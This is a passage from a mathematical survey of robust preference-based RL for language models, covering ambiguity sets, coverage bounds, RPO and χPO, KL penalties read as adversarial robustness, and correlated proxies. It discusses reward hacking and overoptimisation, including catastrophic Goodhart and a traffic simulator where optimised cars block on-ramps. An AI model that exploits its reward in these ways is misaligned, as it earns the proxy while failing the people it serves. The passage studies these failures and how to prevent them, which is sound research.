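The constant adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels. If $\mu$ always gives the worse of the two responses, the better one has a guaranteed lead of 0.9. The proof of the regret bound still holds, with $w(\pi)$ now measuring the error in the difference between $\pi$ and $\mu$, because the regret compares two policies and subtracting $J_{r^*}(\mu)$ from both leaves it unchanged.

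The uncertainty in a response's reward depends on $\mu$, the vector subtracted from its features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, illustrate this with two responses whose feature vectors are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them gives information only about the second feature, so the uncertainty for the first response is unlimited when $\mu$ is zero but small when $\mu$ is $(1,0)$. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting $\mu$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

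*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) recommends taking $\mu$ to be a policy that produced the comparison data. This choice also guarantees that the robust policy is never worse than $\mu$ if the true reward is in the set. The robust policy maximises the worst-case lead over $\mu$, and $\mu$'s lead over itself is zero, so the robust policy's worst-case lead is at least zero.

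### A set of rewards that fit the data

Preference data yield an ambiguity set through the likelihood, the probability that a reward function gives to the recorded choices. The learned reward $\hat r$ has the highest likelihood in its class $\mathcal G$, for example all the functions that a given neural network can represent. Zhan and colleagues keep every reward that fits almost as well:

$$\mathcal R=\Big\{r\in\mathcal G:\ \sum_{i=1}^N\log P_r(o_i)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^N\log P_{\hat r}(o_i)-\zeta\Big\}.$$

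Here $o_i$ is the choice in the $i$-th comparison, $P_r(o_i)$ is its probability under $r$, and the slack $\zeta$ acts as the radius.

If $\mathcal G$ has $M$ members and one of them is the true reward $r^*$, setting the slack $\zeta$ to $\log(M/\delta)$ keeps $r^*$ in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million candidates and $\delta=0.01$, the slack is 18.4. This choice works because, for any fixed $r$, the likelihood under $r$ divided by the likelihood under $r^*$ averages 1 over the datasets that $r^*$ could generate. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$. Summing over all $M$ members, the probability that the ratio exceeds $M/\delta$ for any of them is at most $\delta$. Zhan and colleagues extend the argument to infinite classes by replacing $M$ with the bracketing number, which counts how many preference models in the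 class differ by more than about $1/N$.

The set shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, because a wrong reward's shortfall in log-likelihood grows in proportion to that number while the slack hardly changes. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41 in the Bradley–Terry model. With a slack of 2, roughly the usual value for a 95% interval on a single number, 100 comparisons leave every gap between 0 and 0.82 in the set. With 10,000 comparisons, the range is 0.36 to 0.45. The data don't limit the reward of a third response that resembles neither of these, so only the limits built into $\mathcal G$ apply to it.

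### Coverage when rewards are linear in known features

The regret bound is useful only if $w(\pi^*)$ is small, which depends on coverage, that is, on how well the comparisons represent what the best policy produces. Zhu and colleagues work this out for rewards of the form $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. The feature vector $\phi$ has $d$ entries and is known, for instance from the last hidden layer of a language model, and the data determine only the weights $\theta$. Let $\Sigma$ be the average over the $n$ comparisons of $zz^\top$, where $z$ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated weights satisfy

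$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\ \le\ \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant and $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the possible range of rewards grows. (If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix.) The resulting ambiguity set is an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$. It is narrow along feature directions that the comparisons often tested and long along the others. It is also a coupled set.

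The worst case over an ellipsoid has a closed form, so $w(\pi)$ is the right-hand side above times

$$\Lambda_{\text{lin}}(\pi)=\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi-\phi_\mu)\big\|_2,$$

where $\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the responses that $\pi$ gives. Zhu and colleagues prove that the robust policy's regret is at most $2w(\pi^*)$, so it falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. They also prove a lower bound of the same order. Among problems whose coverage number is at most $\Lambda$, no method can guarantee a regret below a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$.

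Ordinary optimisation can fail on a problem where coverage of the best response is good. Their example has one prompt and four responses.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n-1$ against response 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ against response 1, one against response 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | one against response 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

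Response 2 is much worse than response 3 but wins their only comparison with probability 0.27. When it wins, the estimated weight on the first feature is positive, and ordinary optimisation picks response 1 or 2, for a loss of at least 1. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 do not help, since both have the same first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret stays above 0.1 for every $n$.

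The robust rule penalises responses 1 and 2 because only one comparison tested the first feature. Its regret shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, even though the best response, number 4, appears in no comparison. Response 4 differs from response 3 in the same way that response 1 differs from response 2, so the $n-1$ comparisons indirectly measure response 4's advantage over response 3. Coverage in this sense means that the data tested the relevant differences in features, whether or not annotators saw the response itself.

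### Coverage for general reward models

Reward models are neural networks whose features change during training, so a linear analysis covers them only loosely. Zhan and colleagues drop linearity and define coverage through the errors themselves. For a candidate reward $r$, let $e_r(y,y')$ be the error in the gap between two responses, $[r^*(y)-r^*(y')]-[r(y)-r(y')]$, leaving out the prompt. Their coverage coefficient is

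$$\Lambda(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\,[e_r(y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\,[e_r(y,y')^2]}}\right\}.$$

The denominator is the typical size of the error on the pairs that annotators compared, and the numerator is the average error on the comparison between $\pi$ and the reference policy. The coefficient is large if some reward in the class looks accurate on the data and is badly wrong about $\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust policy falls short of any policy $\pi$ by at most

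$$c\,\Lambda(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal N$ is the bracketing number.

The proof follows the three-line argument. The likelihood set contains the true reward, every reward in the set has a small average error on the data, and $\Lambda(\pi)$ converts that into a small error for $\pi$.

The factor $\kappa$ measures how hard it is to estimate large differences in reward from comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, it equals $2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}$, which is about 22 for a range of 3 and 405 for a range of 6. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with $\kappa^2$, so doubling the range from 3 to 6 increases that number more than 300-fold. A response whose reward is higher by 6 wins 99.8% of its comparisons and one whose reward is higher by 7 wins 99.9%, and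 it takes many comparisons to distinguish those frequencies.

If $\mu$ is one of the policies that produced the data, $\Lambda(\pi)$ is at most the square root of the largest ratio between a response's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under the other data policy. This ratio can be very large for long responses. A policy that makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely makes the whole response 17,000 times as likely. $\Lambda(\pi)$ itself may be far smaller than this bound, because the ratio does not account for what a reward model learns about one response from similar ones.

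Good coverage of individual tokens is not enough. Zhan and colleagues prove this with what amounts to the following example. Responses have two tokens, and the data contain only "ab" and "ba", so each token appears in each position. Both responses are worth 1 whether every "a" is worth 1 and every "b" is worth 0, or the reverse. Annotators therefore choose between them at random in either case, and no number of comparisons can show whether "aa" or "bb" is worth 2. A robust policy can't guarantee a value above 1, which the responses in the data already have.

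Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the difference between the robust and ordinary bounds to distinguish methods that resist overoptimisation from methods that do not. A guarantee based on single-policy coverage needs data that represent only the policy one hopes to match. Without pessimism, the guarantee typically depends on the worst-covered policy in the class, because optimisation might select any policy in it. Their coverage measure is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under $\pi$, which equals one plus the chi-square divergence of $\pi$ from the reference policy.

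### From an ambiguity set to a supervised loss

Neither analysis gives a practical way to train a language model. Zhan and colleagues call their max-min step computationally hard in general, and Zhu and colleagues' closed form needs fixed features. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) removes the adversary from the computation in four steps.

They begin by turning the hard limit on likelihood into a price. The adversary may choose any reward in the class, but a poor fit to the data counts against it:

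$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ is sampled from $\pi$, $y'$ is sampled from a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ that has the same role as $\mu$, and $\mathcal L(r)$ is the average cross-entropy loss of $r$ on the comparisons. A smaller $\eta$ keeps the adversary closer to the best-fitting reward.

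Next they swap the maximum and the minimum, which a minimax theorem allows if the reward class is convex. The inner problem is then ordinary KL-penalised optimisation for a fixed reward. Its solution is the exponential formula $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and its value is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, where $Z_r(x)$ is the sum that normalises the probabilities. That leaves

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

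Finally they invert the formula to write the reward in terms of its own optimal policy, $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$. The terms in $Z_r$ cancel, and apart from a constant the problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\Big\{\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]+\mathcal L\big(\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the usual supervised loss for imitating given responses, here the baseline's. In this form, lowering the policy's reward relative to the baseline amounts to raising the probability of the baseline's responses. The second term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues call the combined method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

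They show what the extra term does using an example with three responses worth 1, 0.5 and 0, where the only data are one comparison in which the first response beat the second. Any policy that gives the second response zero probability minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives the worthless third response half the time. Adding the supervised loss on the winning response moves all the probability to that response.

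For the max-min problem, Liu and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of any policy $\pi$ by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^{R})^2\,\big(\Lambda(\pi)^2+1\big)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt N}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $\iota$ grows slowly with the complexity of the reward class, and the coverage coefficient comes from Zhan and colleagues. The bound has the same rate in $N$ as theirs, but it includes the square of the coverage coefficient. With a coefficient of 10, the factor is 101 instead of 10. The square comes from fixing the weight $\eta$ without knowing how well the data cover $\pi$.

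### Experiments with the supervised loss and later criticism

Liu and colleagues trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters each, one from the Mistral family and one from the Gemma family, with and without the supervised loss. They used the preferred responses in the data as the baseline and set $\eta$ to 0.005 after trying values on held-out data. GPT-4 judged the answers in all three tests.

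| Test | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in direct comparison (%) | 44.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | 21.2 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

Every difference favours RPO, but most are small. The direct comparisons used 150 prompts per model, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so neither result clearly differs from an even split. The probability of the preferred responses stayed higher during training under RPO than under DPO, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence of less overoptimisation. But the supervised loss directly raises that probability, so this would probably have happened whether or not the policy's answers improved. A curve of gold reward against training, like those of Gao and colleagues, would have been a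 more direct test.

Huang and colleagues later proved that the combined loss no longer has a guarantee based on single-policy coverage if the set of possible rewards is not convex. The set of rewards that a neural network can represent is generally not convex, because the average of two networks' scores may be a function that no single network of the same size can produce. Liu and colleagues' proof uses convexity only to swap the maximum and minimum. Their bound for the original max-min problem therefore still holds without convexity, but minimising the supervised loss may no longer solve that problem.

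Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that the guarantees require access to the policy that generated the data, or to a baseline that the data cover well. Developers often lack access to that policy. For example, the responses in UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the Mistral experiment, came from several models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. The objection is more serious for Huang and colleagues, who assume that the reference policy generated the data, than for RPO, which needs only samples from its baseline. The preferred responses provide those samples. If both responses in each pair come from the same distribution, the data cover this baseline well, because no response is more than twice as common among the preferred ones as in the data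 overall. Barla and colleagues' own method avoids the requirement, but their proof covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, with no generalisation between them.

### What the guarantee assumes

The first and third lines of the regret proof rely on the true reward being in the ambiguity set. For a likelihood set, this requires that the reward class contains the true reward, annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the comparisons are independent. Even then, the set excludes the true reward with probability up to $\delta$. Systematic disagreement among annotators can violate the Bradley–Terry assumption, because two groups can each follow the model when their pooled choices do not.

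The bound also requires the data to cover the best policy well. If they do not, the robust policy still competes with every policy the data cover, but it may miss a much better one, as it missed B when B was worth 1.4. Coverage of prompts matters too. Liu and colleagues show that their bound grows by a factor of $k$ if some prompts are up to $k$ times as common in use as in training.

The second line of the proof assumes that the policy solves the max-min problem. A policy whose worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the regret. Errors in the inner minimisation are harder to notice. If the search for the least favourable reward stops early, the computed worst-case value is too high, and a policy may rank highest because the search missed a reward under which it does badly. Zhan and colleagues suggest alternating gradient steps on the policy and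 the reward, with a penalty for poor fit like the one Liu and colleagues use. With neural networks, these steps are not generally guaranteed to reach the true minimum.

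## How the shape of the ambiguity set determines the penalty

When only the reward is uncertain, a policy's worst-case value equals its expected learned reward minus a penalty. The penalty depends only on the shape of the ambiguity set and the policy's occupancy measure, so choosing a set means choosing a penalty. Some sets that look cautious have no effect on training.

### The support function

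Write each reward in the ambiguity set as $\hat r+e$, and let $E$ be the set of possible errors $e$. Expected reward is linear in the reward, so

$$\min_{e\in E}\langle d_\pi,\hat r+e\rangle=J_{\hat r}(\pi)-\max_{e\in E}\langle e,-d_\pi\rangle .$$

The last term is the support function of $E$,

$$\sigma_E(y)=\max_{e\in E}\langle e,y\rangle,$$

evaluated at $y=-d_\pi$. For a vector $y$ of length one, it measures how far the set extends in that direction. If the set is symmetric around the learned reward, the penalty is the quantity $w(\pi)$ from the regret bound.

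Derman and colleagues prove the equivalence in their Theorem 1 for sets in which the adversary chooses errors state by state. For these sets, the robust value of a policy is its ordinary value with $\sigma_{E_s}(-\pi_s)$ subtracted at every state $s$, where $\pi_s$ is the vector of action probabilities in $s$. For a coupled set, the calculation above gives the same result with the occupancy measure in place of $\pi_s$.

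Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reward model is either right, overrates A by 1, or overrates B by 2. A policy that always gives A has a penalty of 1, and one that always gives B has a penalty of 2. A policy that gives A two-thirds of the time and B otherwise has a penalty of 0.67, because neither error can inflate its expected reward by more than that. The penalty is a support function, so doubling every error doubles it. Support functions are also convex, so the penalty for a mixture of two policies is never more than the weighted average of their penalties, which is why robust policies often mix responses.

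### Norm balls

Gadot and colleagues work out the penalty when the errors form a ball of radius $\alpha$ in an $L_p$ norm, meaning that $\|e\|_p=(\sum_{s,a}|e(s,a)|^p)^{1/p}$ is at most $\alpha$. Let $q$ be the number with $1/p+1/q=1$. Hölder's inequality gives

$$\langle -e,d_\pi\rangle\le\|e\|_p\,\|d_\pi\|_q\le\alpha\,\|d_\pi\|_q ,$$

and the adversary reaches this limit by lowering each reward in proportion to $d_\pi(s,a)^{q-1}$, as far as the radius allows.

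The penalty is therefore $\alpha\|d_\pi\|_q$, the radius times the dual norm of the occupancy measure. Here are its values for three policies that choose among four responses to one prompt, with $\alpha=1$:

| Ball | What the adversary lowers | 25% each | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | Always the same response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sup-norm ($p=\infty$) | every reward equally | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $L_2$ | rewards in proportion to visits | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
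| $L_1$ | the most visited response only | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The sup-norm ball is a box with the same width everywhere. It never changes which policy is best, because its dual norm is the sum of the occupancies, which is the same for every policy. Separate intervals with different widths can change which policy is best, because the penalty is then the average width over the policy's visits.

The $L_2$ penalty is smallest when the policy spreads its visits evenly. This helps if errors are equally likely everywhere, but the penalty does not depend on where the comparisons were made. A language model that always gives one thoroughly tested answer has a penalty of $\alpha$, while one that spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 strings of gibberish has a penalty of $\alpha/100$. An $L_2$ ball in each state separately has the same weakness. By Derman and colleagues' Corollary 1, its penalty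 at state $s$ is $\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_2$, which falls as the policy spreads its probability more evenly over actions, whether or not annotators compared them.

### Weighting errors by the data

A reward model is usually most accurate on outputs like those in its training data. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and scale the occupancy measure to sum to one. The data-weighted ball contains every reward whose mean squared difference from the learned reward, averaged over the data, is at most $\varepsilon^2$:

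$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,e(s,a)^2\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

An error on a common output uses up much of this budget, while the same error on a rare output uses little. To find the penalty, split each term of the sum as $d_\pi e=(d_\pi/\sqrt\mu)(\sqrt\mu\,e)$ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\max_e\langle -e,d_\pi\rangle=\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu(s,a)}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,\mu)} .$$

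The second equality follows from expanding the square in the definition of the chi-square divergence. Gadot and colleagues' Corollary 14, for general weighted norms, gives the same penalty. (Their formula for the worst reward, in Corollary 13, leaves out a factor of $w^{-1/p}$, where $w$ is the weight.) They also point out that the adversary can change the reward without limit wherever the weight is zero, so any policy that can produce an output with zero probability under $\mu$ has a worst-case value of minus infinity.

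Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a prompt has two responses, A and B, with learned rewards of 1.0 and 1.5. A policy that always gives the same response has a penalty of $0.2/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is that response's share of the data.

| Share of B in the data | Worst case for always A | Worst case for always B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.87 | B |
| 1% | 0.80 | −0.50 | A |

The preference switches when B's share is about 8%. An unweighted $L_2$ ball would give both choices the same penalty, so B would be preferred at any radius. A policy that can mix the two choices does better still. In the first case it gives B 44% of the time, for a worst-case value of 0.92, and in the second it gives B 3.6% of the time, for a worst-case value of 0.81.

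Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the error in a policy's value under the learned reward is at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. If the ball's radius $\varepsilon$ is at least this root-mean-square error, the true reward is in the ball. But the error is hard to measure because annotators report only which response they prefer, not the true reward.

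Tang and colleagues also bound the factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ from above by the product of a part for prompts and a part for responses. If one kind of prompt makes up 10% of the labelled data but half of the prompts in use, the part for prompts is 1.67, so the bound grows by two-thirds even if the policy answers every prompt exactly as the reference policy does.

The penalty can become very large for long responses. When tokens are independent, $1+\chi^2$ for the whole response is the product of the per-token values, whereas KL divergences add up. A chi-square divergence of 0.01 per token gives a factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ of 2.7 for 200 tokens and 145 for 1,000 tokens. This factor, like the probability ratios in the coverage bounds, does not account for what a reward model learns about one response from similar ones.

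### Measuring from the data policy

The worst cases in the table assume that the scores are accurate in absolute terms. Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so a method for RLHF has to compare the policy with a baseline. If the baseline is the policy that produced the data, $d_\pi-\mu$ replaces $d_\pi$ in the derivation and the penalty becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2(d_\pi\|\mu)}$, which is zero for the data policy.

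This changes the answer in the example. With B at 10% of the data, the data policy has a learned value of 1.05. Always giving B leads it by 0.45 before the penalty but trails it by 0.15 after, because A could be worth 1.07 and B 0.90 without the root-mean-square error exceeding 0.2. Always giving A trails by 0.12 after the penalty, so the data policy is better than either.

With a single prompt, the robust policy differs from the data policy only if the standard deviation of the learned reward over the data exceeds $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, error alone could explain all the variation in the scores. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.15 when B's share is 10% and 0.05 when it is 1%, both below $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

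A baseline also changes the penalty for the sup-norm ball from a constant to $\alpha\sum|d_\pi-\mu|$. This penalty grows as the policy moves away from the data, but no faster when the policy moves towards rare responses than towards common ones.

### A price instead of a limit

Methods for language models usually subtract a multiple of the chi-square divergence itself instead of its square root. This corresponds to an adversary who may choose any error but pays for it. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, derive the general form of this duality, and one of their examples is a price equal to the mean squared error over the data. If the adversary pays $\lambda$ times that quantity, then

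$$\min_e\Big\{\langle e,d_\pi\rangle+\lambda\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,e(s,a)^2\Big\}=-\frac{1+\chi^2(d_\pi\|\mu)}{4\lambda}.$$

Huang and colleagues build a training method, χPO, on this penalty. It changes one line of DPO, replacing the log ratio $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The $z$ term comes from the chi-square penalty, and the $\log z$ term comes from an additional KL penalty. They add the KL penalty because a chi-square penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the step that removes the reward model from the objective then fails.

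The extra term greatly reduces how much optimisation can raise a response's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the optimal policy can multiply that probability by up to $e^{R/\beta}$ under a KL penalty but only by about $1+R/\beta$ under the combined penalty. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Replacing a limit with a penalty makes the weight $\beta$ harder to set. Huang and colleagues' regret bound has a term that grows with $\beta$ times the coverage coefficient of the policy one hopes to match, and another that grows with $1/\beta$. The best $\beta$ balances the two, so it depends on that policy's coverage, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from data. Choosing $\beta$ without regard to coverage still gives a guarantee, but the bound then grows with the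 coverage coefficient instead of its square root.

### The KL penalty as a robust method

The usual KL penalty is also a convex function of the policy, so it too can be interpreted as robustness to changes in the reward. Husain and colleagues prove that maximising expected reward minus any convex penalty gives the same value as a game in which an adversary changes the reward and is penalised for the change. The resulting policy is again optimal for the adversary's reward.

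For the KL penalty, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, calculate that reward. Let $\Delta(x,y)$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers the score of a response. With $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty, the worst choice for a given policy is

$$\Delta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

The adversary lowers the reward of responses that training has made more common and raises the reward of those it has made rarer. In the example with B at 1% of the data, if the reference policy is the one that produced the data and $\beta=0.1$, training raises B's share to 60%. The adversary then lowers B's reward from 1.5 to 1.09 and raises A's from 1.0 to 1.09, so the policy would gain nothing by shifting towards either response.

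KL-penalised training is thus exactly robust to some set of rewards. The two papers that describe this set do so differently. In Derman and colleagues' version, the reward of each response may fall below the learned one by at most $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and may rise without limit, so the set changes whenever the policy does. The logarithm is negative for a response that the policy has made rarer, so that response's reward must be above the learned one. The set therefore excludes the learned reward unless the policy equals the reference policy.

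Brekelmans and colleagues derive a larger set that does not change during training. For each prompt, it contains every change with

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\Delta(x,y)/\beta}\le 1 .$$

This set is the union of Derman and colleagues' sets over all policies. It contains the learned reward, which is on the boundary because $\Delta=0$ makes the sum exactly 1. Which reward in the set is worst still depends on the policy.

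### Whether the implied set contains the true reward

A robust method protects against overoptimisation only if its ambiguity set contains the true reward, and the equivalence does not show that the KL penalty's set contains it. One form of the set depends on the policy and the other on the reference policy and $\beta$, but neither uses any measurement of the reward model's errors.

In the example with B at 1%, if the reward model scores A correctly and overrates B by any amount, the sum is above 1 and the true reward is outside Brekelmans and colleagues' set. More generally, if the reward model's errors average zero under the reference policy, the set contains the true reward only when there are no errors. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average.

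There is a way round this, because comparisons do not fix the constant in the reward. Adding a large enough constant to the true reward brings it into the set, and the guarantee then falls by the same constant. For a single prompt,

$$J_{r^*}(\pi)\ge J_{\hat r}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))/\beta}\big].$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect training, but it determines how much protection the KL penalty provides. Suppose B's true reward is −0.5, the lowest value in the data-weighted ball if the score for A is right. With $\beta=0.1$, the last term is 1.54, which lowers the guaranteed value from 1.09 to −0.45. The trained policy's true reward is 0.10, compared with 0.985 for the reference policy. With $\beta=1$, the last term is 0.06, but training then raises B's share only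 from 1% to 1.6%.

The KL penalty is a poor match for reward errors because it grows too slowly as responses become rarer. If a policy always gives one response, and that response makes up a share $m$ of the data, a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.2 can be wrong about it by up to $0.2/\sqrt m$. The data-weighted penalty equals this maximum error, while the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of $1/m$.

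| Share of the response in the data | Data-weighted penalty, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | KL penalty, $\beta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 1.8 |
| 0.0001% | 200 | 2.8 |

A larger $\beta$ could match the data-weighted penalty in one row, but no single value matches it in every row. Huang and colleagues argue more generally that KL regularisation is "too weak" to prevent overfitting to the reward model. They prove that the chi-square divergence measures how well a reward model's accuracy on reference-policy responses transfers to another policy, and say that KL does not.

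The mismatch is worst when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are rare but not exponentially rare. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes a failure that Kwa and colleagues named catastrophic Goodhart in 2024, in which the learned reward grows without limit while the KL divergence stays small. Suppose a response has a probability of $10^{-12}$ under the reference policy, a learned reward of 10,000 and a true reward of 0. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time gains 100 in learned reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.22 but a chi-square divergence of $10^8$. If all other scores are right, the root-mean-square error is only 0.01. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the data-weighted penalty is 100, which cancels the gain. The 2026 paper proves that a limit on Rényi divergences, a family that includes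 a form of chi-square, keeps the learned reward bounded for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

The same policy can be robust to two different ambiguity sets, and which one a paper reports depends on which form of the objective it uses. An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for acting more randomly, differs from a KL penalty towards the uniform policy only by a constant, so the two produce the same policy. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the robust interpretations nevertheless differ. Under the KL penalty, the adversary lowers some rewards and raises others, while under the entropy bonus, its worst-case choice never lowers any reward.

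Husain and colleagues tested entropy bonuses on two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot. They trained on a reward whose low values they had raised, by about 5 for the pendulum and 3 for the robot, and measured performance on the original reward. A moderate bonus did better than none on both tasks, and the largest bonuses did worse than moderate ones. The results show that entropy can help when the reward is wrong, but the researchers designed these errors by hand, so the results don't show that entropy suits the errors of a reward model trained on comparisons.

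Wang and colleagues call KL control a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage that a faulty reward can do without correcting the reward. They would rather correct the reward first and then optimise it. Hahami and colleagues describe one such correction, which also uses a KL divergence but applies it to beliefs about the reward instead of to the policy. Their adversary replaces the believed distribution of each response's reward with a worse one and pays $\beta'$ times the KL divergence between the two. The corrected reward is

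$$-\beta'\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta'}\big],$$

where the average is over the believed distribution. If that distribution is normal, the correction subtracts its variance divided by $2\beta'$. With $\beta'=1$, a response whose reward is uncertain by 0.1 loses 0.005, and one whose reward is uncertain by 1 loses 0.5. If both are equally common under the policy and equally common under the reference policy, the ordinary KL penalty charges them the same. Hahami and colleagues note that $\beta'$ need not equal the weight on the policy's own KL penalty, since one sets the caution about the reward and the other limits how far the policy moves.

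## Ambiguity sets defined by correlation with the learned reward

A data-weighted ball needs a radius in units of reward, and comparisons do not provide one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead measures the quality of a learned reward by its correlation with the true reward. Correlation has no units and does not change if either reward is rescaled or shifted by a constant. The ambiguity set contains the rewards that correlate with the learned one to a given degree, and the resulting penalty again depends on the chi-square divergence.

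### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

Scale every occupancy measure to sum to one, and write $d_{\text{ref}}$ for that of the reference policy. Let $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma^*$ be the standard deviations of the learned and true rewards over $d_{\text{ref}}$. The standardised rewards

$$\hat z=\frac{\hat r-J_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\hat\sigma},\qquad z^*=\frac{r^*-J_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma^*}$$

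have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call $\hat r$ a correlated proxy if

$$\rho=\mathbb E_{d_{\text{ref}}}[\hat z\,z^*]>0 .$$

Here $r$ is the correlation, and the "proxy" in "$r$-correlated proxy" is any reward that stands in for the true one, whether learned from data or written by hand.

The correlation is averaged only over the reference policy's outputs, so the two rewards may differ by any amount on outputs that policy never produces, and by a great deal on outputs it rarely produces. Suppose a reward model is right about everything except one response of average quality, which it overrates by 10 standard deviations. If that response makes up 0.01% of the reference policy's output, the correlation is still 0.995.

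Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, but optimising speed leads the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so that the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

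Reward hacking in this sense is more severe than overoptimisation. For example, a training run that has lost half of its early gain in true reward is overoptimised, but its policy still earns more true reward than the reference policy.

### ORPO

The difference $\hat z-\rho z^*$ has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$ under the reference policy. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to it gives the paper's main theorem:

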